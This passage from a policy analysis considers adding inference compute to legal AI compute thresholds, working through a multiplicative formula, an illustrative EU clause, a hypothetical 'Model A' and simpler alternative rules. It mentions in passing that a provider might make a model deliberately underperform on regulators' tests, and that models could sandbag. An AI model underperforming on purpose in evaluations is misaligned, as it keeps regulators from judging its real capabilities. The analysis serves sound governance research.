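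The exchange rate also has to come from data based on the law's definition of training compute. Ruiloba Portilla's token counts gave r = 0.86 for two groups of models one order of magnitude apart in estimated training compute. Suppose those estimates left out generation, and that counting it would double the smaller models' totals and leave the larger models' unchanged. The gap would shrink to 0.7 orders of magnitude and r would fall to 0.60. At 1,000 times the reference inference, the lower r alone would move Model A from above 10²⁶ FLOP to below it.

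## Writing the formula into law

A training run normally has one developer and an end date, and its total compute never falls afterwards. A training threshold therefore leaves little doubt about what the law classifies, who must report it and when. Inference compute can come from a provider, another company or a user, and the amount can rise or fall at any time after release. Even with agreed values for r, S and i_0, a legislator would still have to decide what to classify, who must report it and when.

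### What the law would classify

The AI Act and the two state laws classify models, which suits training compute because Model A's training took 10²⁴ FLOP however the model is used. Inference compute varies with the use. At r = 0.7, Model A's effective compute ranges from 10²⁴ FLOP for a short reply to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP when another company's software makes 100 short attempts at a problem. A statute could assign the model one figure from this range, classify each setting separately, or classify the finished product.

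If the law classified each setting separately, it would cover Model A's reasoning mode but not its quick mode. Requirements for evaluations and incident reports could apply to one setting alone. Cybersecurity requirements could not, because the provider has to protect the model's parameters from theft, and both modes use the same parameters.

Classifying the product, meaning the model and the software around it, would come closest to what users get. But one model can be part of thousands of products, each with its own value of i. Erben and colleagues find it hard to say when an updated model becomes a new one, citing OpenAI's frequent updates. Products change even more often, for instance whenever someone raises the number of retries.

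Classifying the model once, by the highest inference compute its provider offers, is probably the most practical choice. The model's status then changes only when the provider changes that maximum or the regulator changes the constants. A provider with a rarely used deep reasoning mode would have to meet the duties for the whole model, but Ord worries about precisely this kind of occasional heavy use.

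### Who would be bound

The AI Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever the providers are based (Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A customer who only runs Model A doesn't become its provider, no matter how many attempts the customer makes.

Erben and colleagues treat inference techniques as something people adopt downstream, after the developer has finished, and therefore exclude them from thresholds aimed at developers. They add that combining training compute with downstream inference compute could still be useful in some contexts, but don't say which.

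Their reasoning applies to the customer who makes 100 attempts. It applies less well to reasoning models, because the extra inference is part of the developer's product. The developer trains the model to write long answers and often chooses and sells the effort settings.

The EU has a test for when a downstream company becomes a provider. HumanXAI (2026) describes it as a one-third rule in the European Commission's guidelines, based on the compute a company uses to fine-tune somebody else's model. Inference alone can't meet this test because it doesn't change the model's parameters. Applying the same fraction to inference wouldn't help either, because a third of Model A's training compute is 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, enough for 1.8 trillion tokens, while 100 short attempts at a problem take only 10¹⁶ FLOP.

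A downstream company would also struggle to comply. It usually doesn't know a closed model's training compute, so it can't calculate effective compute, and it can't secure parameters it doesn't have. At most, it could report how many tokens its product uses per task.

Senate Bill 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, dealt with some downstream changes. As Pistillo and Villalobos explain, its "covered model derivative" category included a copy of a covered model combined with other software. This could have included agents, but only if the underlying model was already above the threshold. The bill would not have covered Model A or any agent built on it.

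The fairest division is probably to make the provider responsible for the inference it offers and leave other cases to the Commission's power of designation. A provider can limit its own product, but it can't reliably tell when a customer is combining many requests into one task.

### When the duty would arise

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met", according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52*. Erben and colleagues set out what a provider typically knows about training compute at each stage:

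| Stage | Typical timing | Knowledge of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | very uncertain |
| Design of the model | 1–3 months before | rough estimate |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | estimate based on tests |
| Commitment of resources | a few days to 2 weeks before | high confidence |
| End of training | usually 2–6 months after the start | final figure |

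One report proposes requiring providers to give notice when they commit their resources, and to report again after training and once the model is final. Its timings are approximate, and elsewhere it puts this commitment three to four weeks before training.

At that stage, Model A's provider knows how much compute it will use for training, but not how long the model's reasoning will be, which depends partly on reinforcement learning that hasn't happened yet. A similar problem arises with models that developers train continuously, with no clear final run. For those, Erben and colleagues suggest that the provider give notice when it commits to a plan that it expects to exceed the threshold within a set period. For inference, the equivalent trigger would be the provider's decision to offer a particular setting.

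A released model could cross the threshold later if its provider adds a setting that lets it reason for longer or launches an agent that works for hours. The provider decides when to make either change, so it can measure inference compute and notify the Commission beforehand.

A change in the constants is harder on providers. If the Commission raised r from 0.55 to 0.6, the effective compute of Model A's 30,000-token reply would rise from 9.1 × 10²⁴ to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider would suddenly have new duties without having changed anything. Erben and colleagues want regulators to avoid such surprises while a model is in development, and suggest publishing the likely range of future thresholds. A published range for r could serve the same purpose.

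### Presumption and rebuttal

A provider may rebut the EU presumption by submitting "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with its notification, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. If the Commission rejects them, the presumption stands. The California and New York definitions include no such procedure, so a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier model whatever its abilities.

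Adding an inference term would make a conclusive rule much harsher. Small errors in r change effective compute so much that the rule would bind some providers by mistake, and they would need a way to challenge the result.

They would also be better able to do so than providers are now. Erben and colleagues point out that a provider who notifies before training has no model to test and can do little more than compare its plans with existing models. A model that crosses the threshold through inference already exists, so its provider can measure its performance at the setting in question.

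The main effect of the formula would then be that the provider has to show that the presumption is wrong, whereas otherwise the Commission must notice that a model has improved and make the case for designation itself. This could be worthwhile even if r is inaccurate. But the provider would have an incentive to make the model perform badly in the tests, so the Commission would have to repeat at least some of them.

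A legislator could also attach lighter duties to models that cross the threshold only because of inference compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a 2024 US proposal with two tiers. Developers would register lower-tier models and run benchmarks on them, and would need a safety plan and a permit for upper-tier models. If a combined threshold triggered only registration and testing, a wrong value of r would do less damage.

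The law would also need a way for models to lose their classification. According to Mishcon's *Article 52 Procedure*, Article 52(5) lets the provider of a model that the Commission has designated request reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The procedure doesn't cover models classified by training compute, which hardly need it because their training compute can't fall. Inference compute, however, falls as soon as a provider withdraws a model's deepest setting. The law should take that reduction into account, but it would need a waiting period to stop providers from withdrawing a setting just before a review and restoring it afterwards.

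### Where to put the constants

A legislator could put the constants r, S and i_0 in the main text of the law, in an annex that the regulator may amend, or in guidance. They would be hardest to change in the main text and easiest to change in guidance, but the Commission's guidelines aren't binding, so a provider could dispute every value set there.

S belongs in the main text because it determines how small a model the law can cover, and therefore how many developers it affects. Choosing S is a political decision as much as a technical one. The values of r and i_0 depend more on evidence, so they fit better in an annex. Guidance could cover details such as how to count cached tokens.

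Erben and colleagues recommend reviewing the training threshold twice a year and having a permanent expert body follow the evidence. They also ask whether the regulator could have its own budget for experiments on algorithmic efficiency, since these are extremely expensive at the scale of leading models. Measuring r requires the same kind of experiment. Without its own results, the regulator would depend on data from companies that benefit from a low r. Erben and colleagues already expect companies to disclose information strategically if it can influence the training threshold.

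Recital 5 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, shows how the EU might word a power to set the constants. Where the AI Act overlaps with product safety law, the Commission may identify the cases, the products and the requirements that can be limited, but it must not reduce the level of protection. A power over r could similarly specify which constants the Commission may change, what evidence it must use and the range within which it may change them.

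### Whether Article 51(3) is enough

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to adopt *delegated acts*, binding measures made under powers granted by the legislature, "to amend the thresholds" in the article's first two paragraphs. The Commission must also supplement benchmarks and indicators when technological developments make this necessary. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, based on the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, still gives the threshold as 10²⁵ FLOP and marks no changes from the Omnibus.

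The second paragraph is the obstacle because it sets the threshold for computation "used for its training". Inference for a customer isn't used for training in any ordinary sense, and recital 111 refers to activities before deployment. The natural use of the power is to change the figure. For example, Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP because they think the current threshold covers too many models. Replacing training compute with effective compute would instead change the quantity being measured.

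There are three reasonable arguments for a broader reading:

- Article 51(3) refers to thresholds in both paragraphs, but the first contains no number. "Thresholds" must therefore mean more than figures.
- Recital 111, in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations" for capabilities. This suggests that the legislature didn't regard it as the only possible measure.
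- The multiplicative formula can be rearranged so that it measures only training compute.

The rearranged formula is

C_T > 10²⁵ / (i / i_0)ʳ

with the same cap on the adjustment as before. In this form, the threshold falls as inference rises. For Model A's 30,000-token reply, the threshold is about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and the model's training compute of 10²⁴ exceeds it. The Commission could argue that it had only amended the threshold for models that reason at length.

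A court would probably consider the formula's effects rather than its algebraic form. Providers would have to measure a new quantity, and with S = 2 the law could cover models trained with a hundredth of the compute set by the current threshold. The EU's founding treaties allow delegated acts to change only non-essential parts of a law, and an extension this large looks essential. A single lower threshold for models with a reasoning mode would be more likely to survive a legal challenge, though it would still require a broad reading of the law.

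One of the Commission's two safer options is to add effective compute to the indicators it uses to evaluate whether a model has high-impact capabilities under Article 51(1). The indicator would not by itself create a presumption that a model has those capabilities, so the Commission would still have to assess the model.

The Commission could also use a delegated act under Article 52(4) to amend Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designating individual models. The compute criterion in that list, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, again covers only training compute, either measured in FLOP or estimated from cost, time or energy. The Commission could add inference compute as a separate criterion. Because it designates models one at a time, it could take account of each model's actual exchange rate instead of using one value for all.

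Under Article 97 of the *EU AI Act*, these powers run for five years from 1 August 2024 and renew automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Either institution can also block an individual delegated act.

A full combined trigger would therefore most likely require an amendment to the Act, which need not take years. The Commission published its draft of the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, according to Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act* (2026), and the final regulation is dated 8 July 2026. But the legislature was under pressure to postpone duties due to apply that August, and an inference term would have no such deadline.

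### The California and New York definitions

California's list of what counts as training ends with "other material modifications" by the developer. A regulator would have a weak argument that this phrase covers a much deeper reasoning setting, because the setting leaves the parameters unchanged. Courts also often read a general phrase at the end of a list in line with the specific items before it, and the items here, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, are both ways of training.

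The California Department of Technology can recommend a new definition but can't adopt one, so adding an inference term would require a bill. New York's definition has nearly the same wording, and the same argument applies. Even an agency that can make rules under a statute normally can't replace a quantity the statute defines.

The vetoed Senate Bill 1047 was more flexible. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, California's Government Operations Agency would have updated the threshold from 2027. An earlier draft also covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024.

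That draft compared performance directly and needed no exchange rate. It also fixed the year of comparison, so better algorithms would not have kept raising the standard. But it still relied on expectations based on a model's training compute, and it didn't specify how much inference to allow in the tests. Model A might have matched the comparison model when given 100 attempts but fallen well short with one.

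### Earlier laws with weighted quantities

Legislators and regulators have used conversion factors before. US export controls on computers use *Adjusted Peak Performance* (APP), which the Export Administration Regulations define as the sum of the processors' peak speeds in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, each multiplied by a weight. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for other processors. A computer with a peak speed of 100 trillion FLOP per second scores 90 *weighted teraflops* if it uses only vector processors and 30 if it uses none.

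These weights are crude, but a manufacturer can calculate the result from the computer's design before selling it, and the result doesn't depend on which software the buyer chooses. As computers became faster, the US Commerce Department could raise the control level without changing the weights.

APP replaced an older and more complicated measure in 2006. But it ignores the low-precision arithmetic that AI chips mainly use, so the department wrote a different measure when it began to control those chips in 2022.

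Climate law offers a closer parallel. The *global warming potential* of a gas converts a tonne of it into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. It is the warming effect of one tonne of the gas over a chosen period, divided by the effect of one tonne of carbon dioxide over the same period:

CO₂ equivalent = tonnes of gas × global warming potential

The period is usually 100 years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, put the 100-year figure for methane at 21 in 1995 and 28 in 2013. The 2013 figure over 20 years was 84. The factor therefore depends on a political choice of period as well as on physics, but the choice is the same for everyone.

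Article 5 of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, based its conversion factors on the IPCC's work and let the member countries revise them. Any revision applied only to commitments for periods agreed afterwards, so no country's existing target changed. The EU's legislature requires governments to report emissions in carbon dioxide equivalents but leaves the factors to the Commission, which sets them in Delegated Regulation 2020/1044.

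An inference term could borrow this legal structure, but the exchange rate r has no comparable physical basis. A tonne of methane has nearly the same long-term effect on the climate whoever releases it, and the emitter can't change that effect. The value of r, however, differs between tasks and model families, and a developer may be able to change it through reinforcement learning.

Errors in r also matter more than errors in methane's factor, because r is an exponent. Methane's factor rose by a third in 18 years, and so did the calculated contribution of a given amount of methane. If r rose from 0.5 to 1, effective compute at 1,000 times the reference amount would be about 32 times as high.

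Governments could supply the missing institutional pieces. They could choose a standard set of tasks, much as climate negotiators chose a 100-year period for comparing greenhouse gases, and appoint a scientific body to publish a value of r for those tasks. Every provider would then know the rate in advance, but it could still be badly wrong for a particular model.

### An illustrative clause

The following clause is the author's own, written as an addition to Article 51 of the AI Act. It does not come from any existing law or proposal.

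1. A general-purpose AI model shall also be presumed to have high-impact capabilities when its effective compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.
2. Effective compute is the model's training compute multiplied by (i / i_0)ʳ. This factor shall be no less than 1 and no more than 100.
3. The value of i is the average number of tokens that the model generates per reference task, including discarded attempts, at the highest setting that the provider offers to any customer. For a model with published parameters, the Annex sets the value of i.
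4. Tokens generated to train the model shall count only as training compute.
5. A provider shall measure i before it offers a new highest setting. If the presumption applies, the provider shall notify the Commission within two weeks of the measurement and before it offers the setting.
6. The provider may rebut the presumption by showing that, at this setting, the model scores below the reference models in every domain tested.
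7. A provider that withdraws the setting from all customers may request reclassification after six months.
8. The Annex shall list r, i_0, the reference tasks and the reference models. The Commission may amend the Annex once a year by delegated act. New values shall apply only to settings first offered at least six months later.

The limit of 100 in paragraph 2 means that S = 2. The reference models would be those trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP and released in a fixed year, and the regulator would test them at ordinary inference levels. Because paragraph 3 counts tokens instead of FLOP, the provider does not have to convert one into the other.

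### Model A under the clause

Suppose the Annex sets r at 0.7 and i_0 at 1,000 tokens. Before launching a deep reasoning mode, Model A's provider runs 500 reference tasks four times each, and the model generates an average of 30,000 tokens per task. The test takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the training compute, so measuring i is not a great burden.

The adjustment is 30⁰·⁷, or 10.8, so effective compute is 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just enough for the presumption to apply. If the provider used the Commission's 30% margin to justify a training estimate of 9 × 10²³ FLOP instead of 10²⁴, effective compute would be 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the provider would not have to notify the Commission.

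The developer could also shorten the model's reasoning to avoid the clause. The clause starts to apply at about 26,800 tokens per problem, so a mode that averages 26,000 would stay below the threshold. If a customer then asked each question twice, they would use 52,000 tokens per problem, more than the original mode uses, and no one would have a duty as a result.

If the provider keeps the longer mode, it must notify the Commission within two weeks and before the launch. The notification would contain the estimate of training compute, the token counts and the test settings. The provider also submits a rebuttal with these invented scores:

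| Domain | Model A, deep reasoning mode | Reference models |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 71% | 68% |
| Science questions | 60% | 66% |
| Long documents | 48% | 61% |

The rebuttal fails because Model A does better in mathematics. If the clause used the average score, the rebuttal would succeed, because Model A averages 60% and the reference models average 65%. Uneven results like these are likely, since extra inference helps more on some tasks than on others. The legislator would have to decide whether strength in one domain is enough to defeat a rebuttal, and the answer might depend on whether that domain is mathematics or biology.

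A year later, the Commission reduces r to 0.6 because of new experiments. At that value, Model A's effective compute would be 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold. But under paragraph 8 the new value applies only to new settings, so Model A keeps its status while a competitor can launch an identical model without any duties. Model A's provider could withdraw the mode, wait six months and request reclassification, or make a small change and call the result a new setting.

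The legislator could fix this by applying reductions in r to every model immediately and increases only to new settings. Model A would then leave the regime. But if the next review raised r back to 0.7, Model A would stay outside it, even though its provider still offered the mode that had brought it in.

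## Simpler rules that aim at the same models

Most of the difficulties with Model A under the illustrative clause came from the inference term. A rule based on training compute alone would avoid them, but it might cover models that nobody runs with heavy inference.

### Lowering the training threshold

In the multiplicative formula, extra inference can raise effective compute by at most a factor of 10^S. If anyone can increase inference after release, the relevant figure for a model is therefore its maximum, C_T × 10^S. That maximum exceeds a threshold T when

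C_T > T / 10^S

A threshold on maximum effective compute is equivalent to a lower threshold on training compute. With S = 2, a threshold of 10²⁶ becomes 10²⁴, and the EU's 10²⁵ becomes 10²³. The exchange rate and the reference amount don't affect the threshold, because they determine only how much inference a model needs to reach its maximum. At r = 0.7, it needs 720 times the reference amount, and using the maximum means assuming that somebody will run that much inference.

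Ruiloba Portilla supports the premise. He argues that inference can add only a limited amount at a given level of training compute, and that training thresholds should allow for this possible gain. He leaves open how large the allowance should be.

The main gain is certainty, because a developer can work out from its training plan whether the law will apply, and nothing that it or its customers later do with the model changes the answer. Nobody has to count tokens or group requests into tasks, and open-weight models need no special treatment. In the EU, the Commission could probably make the change under its existing power to amend the threshold.

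The value of S still matters, because an error of half an order of magnitude moves the threshold by a factor of about three, and the experiments gave values from zero to 4. But the legislator deals with that uncertainty once, when choosing the number, so developers don't have to deal with it in every calculation.

Dividing by 10^S also assumes that the original threshold was meant for models using ordinary amounts of inference. That is plausible for the 10²⁶ in Executive Order 14110, which predates o1, but California adopted the same figure a year after o1 appeared. A legislator who chose 10²⁶ with heavy inference already in mind should not divide it by 100.

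### How many more models

The available counts are more than a year old. They come from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), from two pages by Epoch AI, and from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the MIRI treaty proposal that Ruiloba Portilla examined.

| Training compute | Models above it | Date | Source |
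|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | April 2025 | Kumar and Manning |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 33, and possibly 22 more | mid-2025 | Epoch AI |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 50 to 100 | mid-2025 | Scher and colleagues |
| 10²³ FLOP | at least 324 | May 2025 | Epoch AI |

Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ would have increased the number of models covered from two to at least 50. Lowering it from 10²⁵ to 10²³ would have increased the number about tenfold. These figures are uncertain because Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision.

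A combined trigger is meant to reach some of the additional models. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so no current threshold covers it, but one of 10²⁴ would. The smaller gpt-oss-20b took about 5.5 × 10²³ and would be covered only at 10²³.

The totals have grown since. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold. They presumably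 want a higher one, so a proposal to divide it by 100 would meet a lot of resistance.

The cost of training suggests who the additional developers would be. According to Scher and colleagues, a run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. A run of 10²⁴ would take a week on 1,600 chips, worth about $50 million, which is still beyond most universities. A run of 10²³ needs only 160 chips for a week, which a university or small firm could rent.

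Tying the threshold to the largest training run so far could stop the number of covered models from growing every year. Kumar and Manning forecast that a rule covering every model within one order of magnitude of that run would add 14 to 16 models a year between 2025 and 2028. If the law used S as the width of this band, it would cover every model that could, with extra inference, perform as well as the largest one ordinarily does. The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities is similar, since it also compares a model with the most advanced models.

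With S = 2, such a rule might cover about 30 new models a year. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, each order of magnitude of model size accounts for roughly a tenth as much total training compute as the one above it. Each model in it also uses roughly a tenth as much compute, so neighbouring bands contain similar numbers of models. The true number would be higher, because their data leave out many smaller models. A bigger drawback is that once somebody trained a model more than 100 times larger, the rule would stop covering new models of a previously covered size, although they would be no less dangerous.

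### Ord's objection and his two-tier rule

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considers adding inference to the threshold and expects serious problems. Training thresholds regulate AI systems themselves and are meant to separate those that could be dangerous from those that can't be. A combined threshold would also depend on how somebody uses the system, which Ord considers a different and more difficult kind of rule.

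The illustrative clause has this problem, since Model A's status depends on which setting its provider sells. A lower training threshold mostly avoids it. But a model's maximum isn't completely fixed either, because S can grow after release as companies extend the range over which extra inference helps, even if the model's parameters stay the same.

Ord offers a rule of thumb much like the multiplicative formula, in which each order of magnitude of inference counts as 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training. It has no cap, and he warns against relying on it too heavily.

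He tentatively suggests a two-tier alternative. The law would cover every system with more than 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training. It would also cover systems above a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, if their developers had post-trained them to benefit from heavy inference. He has in mind systems like OpenAI's deep research, an agent based on o3, which he thinks may well outperform a system pre-trained with 10²⁶ FLOP even if it is technically below that threshold.

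Ord concedes that this rule is more complex and has fewer bright lines. The hardest part is deciding what counts as post-training for heavy inference. A law could define it by the training method, such as reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers after long reasoning. A developer would know in advance whether it planned to use that method, and a regulator could check the training records. Or the law could require a test of how much a model's score rises with ten times more tokens, but this would bring back most of the problems of measuring r.

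The distinction also matters less than it did when Ord wrote. GPT-5.6, Kimi K3 and gpt-oss all have settings for reasoning effort. If most new models above 10²⁴ FLOP have had reasoning training, the two-tier rule covers almost the same models as a single threshold of 10²⁴. The two-tier rule would mainly exempt models that developers release before reasoning training. That exemption is risky because another company could add the training at a fraction of the original cost, and repeated sampling works without it.

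The gap between the tiers could arguably also be smaller. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that, on three benchmarks, a model without reasoning training would need ten times the training compute to match a reasoning model of similar scale. That would put the lower tier at 10²⁵ instead of 10²⁴. However, the estimate reflects how long those models reasoned in the tests, and a determined user could have them reason for longer.

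### Separate limits for pre-training and post-training

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would stop the development of superintelligence until it can proceed safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce three limits:

| Limit | Applies to | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | any training run | advance report with code and data; approval by US and Chinese inspectors |
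| 10²³ FLOP | post-training | ban above the limit |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | any training run | ban above the limit |

The post-training limit exists because dozens of models above 10²⁴ FLOP are already in use, many of them with public weights. Scher and colleagues think governments can't stop people from running these models but can stop large modifications. Any further training, including reinforcement learning, counts as post-training if the model predates the treaty. Prompting and other techniques that leave the parameters unchanged don't count.

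The treaty therefore limits the training that makes heavy inference useful, but not the inference itself. How much this restricts a developer depends on the size of the model. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. If 20% of this came after the main run, as estimated, its post-training used eight times the limit. For Model A, the limit is a tenth of the compute used in its original training, which may be enough to teach it to reason.

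Scher and colleagues set the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP partly to leave a margin for better algorithms. If S is 2, heavy inference could use up two orders of magnitude of that margin. The lowest limit, 10²² FLOP, partly compensates for this, because inspectors would have to approve every model trained with more than that, and with S = 2 those are the only models that inference could raise above 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute. They chose 10²² for other reasons: hobbyists are unlikely to exceed it by accident, and models of that size have so far seemed harmless.

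The treaty would also ban clusters with more computing capacity than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. This would slow inference for large numbers of users, but do little to slow a single difficult task. Running Model A at full rated speed, 16 H100s could use 10,000 times the compute of an ordinary reply in about two minutes.

Other treaty proposals use limits of a similar size. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes one by Bilge that would reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory, and one by Miotti and Wasil that would do so above 10²⁴ FLOP.

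An ordinary law is unlikely to ban models of this size, but it could use the separate post-training figure. A duty to report any post-training above 10²³ FLOP would be easier to apply than Ord's test, because it depends on the amount of compute instead of its purpose. However, it would miss reasoning training that uses less compute than that, which may be enough for a small model.

### A compute filter followed by capability tests

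Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder a measure is, the lighter and more provisional the duties attached to it should be. A low threshold that covers a hundred harmless models is a serious problem if each model needs a full safety programme, but a much smaller one if developers only have to notify the regulator and run some tests. Heim and Koessler compare this to the approach of US environmental regulators, who first check whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a certain level and carry out a thorough risk assessment only if it does.

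Heim and Koessler don't specify how much inference the tests should allow. With illustrative figures, a rule that did so might work like this:

1. A developer that plans to train a model with at least 10²⁴ FLOP notifies the regulator beforehand and protects the parameters from theft.
2. Before release, the developer tests the model for dangerous abilities, with tools and up to 50 million tokens per attempt.
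3. If the model reaches a fixed score, the full duties apply. Otherwise, the developer may drop the precautions.
4. The developer repeats the tests before it offers a deeper reasoning setting, and in any case after a year, because inference techniques improve.

The budget of 50 million tokens comes from AISI's hacking experiments. At AISI's average of about $10 per attempt, a thousand attempts would cost around $10,000. Even if Model A used the full budget every time, a thousand attempts would take about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1% of its training compute.

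This rule doesn't need r or i_0, because the tests show what the model can do with a lot of inference. S matters only for choosing the filter. Some developers run unnecessary tests if the legislator sets S too high, and the law misses some models if S is too low.

Even if a model doesn't deliberately underperform, its score at 50 million tokens may be well below what it can achieve, and a user may use more tokens than the test allows. The regulator could run the tests at two token limits and treat a steep rise in score between them as a reason for caution.

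### The rules applied to three models

The table below compares these rules for three hypothetical models. The first, Model A, was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and has a reasoning mode that averages 30,000 tokens per task. The second, a popular small chatbot, was trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly less than gpt-oss-20b, and writes only short replies. The third, a larger model, was trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, and has a reasoning mode like Model A's.

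The target is 10²⁶ FLOP, as in California and New York, with r = 0.7, S = 2 and 1,000 tokens as the reference amount. Except in the treaty, each rule applies at its threshold as well as above it, so that Model A's status doesn't depend on a rounding error.

| Rule | Model A | Small chatbot | Larger model | When the developer knows | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ on training compute | not covered | not covered | not covered | before training | training plan, chip records |
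| Combined formula, 10²⁶ | not covered (1.1 × 10²⁵); covered from 720,000 tokens per task | not covered | covered (2.2 × 10²⁶) | before offering the reasoning mode | training compute, token counts on reference tasks |
| 10²⁴ on training compute | covered | not covered | covered | before training | training plan, chip records |
| Ord's two tiers | covered | not covered | covered | when planning the post-training | training compute, post-training records |
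| MIRI treaty | allowed with approval | allowed with approval | banned | before training | code, data, estimated FLOP, inspections |
| Filter at 10²⁴, then tests | tested; full duties depend on the score | not covered | tested; full duties depend on the score | notice before training; full duties after the tests | training compute, then test scores |

The combined formula and the lower threshold lead to the same result for the larger model, but at different times. The lower threshold applies while the developer is still planning the run, whereas the combined formula applies only once there is a reasoning mode to measure. The results differ for Model A because the lower threshold treats it as if somebody will use 720 times the ordinary inference, although the model's provider offers only 30 times.

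Of these rules, only the treaty's approval requirement covers the small chatbot. Leaving it out seems right if the concern is what a model can do. If the concern is how many people rely on a model, Heim and Koessler suggest combining training compute with the number of users. The EU's Digital Services Act already uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to identify the largest online platforms.

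The drawback of the simple approach is clearer for the chatbot at the EU's threshold. Dividing 10²⁵ by 100 gives 10²³, so the law would cover the chatbot even though it writes only short replies. The combined formula would cover it only if it used about 72 times the reference amount of inference compute. But if its weights are public, anyone can run it with that much.

### When the combined formula does better

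A training threshold gives the same result for a company that uses Model A for short customer service replies as for one that has it work on each software vulnerability for days. If the law places duties on the *deployer*, the company that runs the model in its own product and decides how long it works, the rule has to account for inference compute in some way.

The combined formula can be rearranged to give the inference at which a deployer's duties begin:

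i = i_0 × (T / C_T)^(1/r)

A regulator could calculate this limit and publish it for each model, so deployers wouldn't need to know the training compute. They can also measure inference per task more easily than the provider can. The limits for a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would be:

| r | Model A (10²⁴ FLOP) | Larger model (2 × 10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10,000 × i_0 | 25 × i_0 |
| 0.7 | 720 × i_0 | 10 × i_0 |
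| 1.0 | 100 × i_0 | 5 × i_0 |

Over this range of r, the limit varies by a factor of five for the larger model and by a factor of 100 for Model A, which makes it nearly useless for Model A. The formula is much more reliable for models within about a factor of ten of the threshold, because inference compute then has to make up a smaller shortfall.

The formula could also be used to grant exemptions from a lower training threshold. A provider whose model exceeds 10²⁴ FLOP could avoid the full duties by enforcing a limit on inference per task and giving the regulator records that prove it. Only providers who wanted the exemption would have to measure inference. Model A's provider would qualify with its 30,000-token reasoning mode, although customers could still combine many requests into one task. The exemption couldn't apply to open-weight models, because nobody could enforce the limit.
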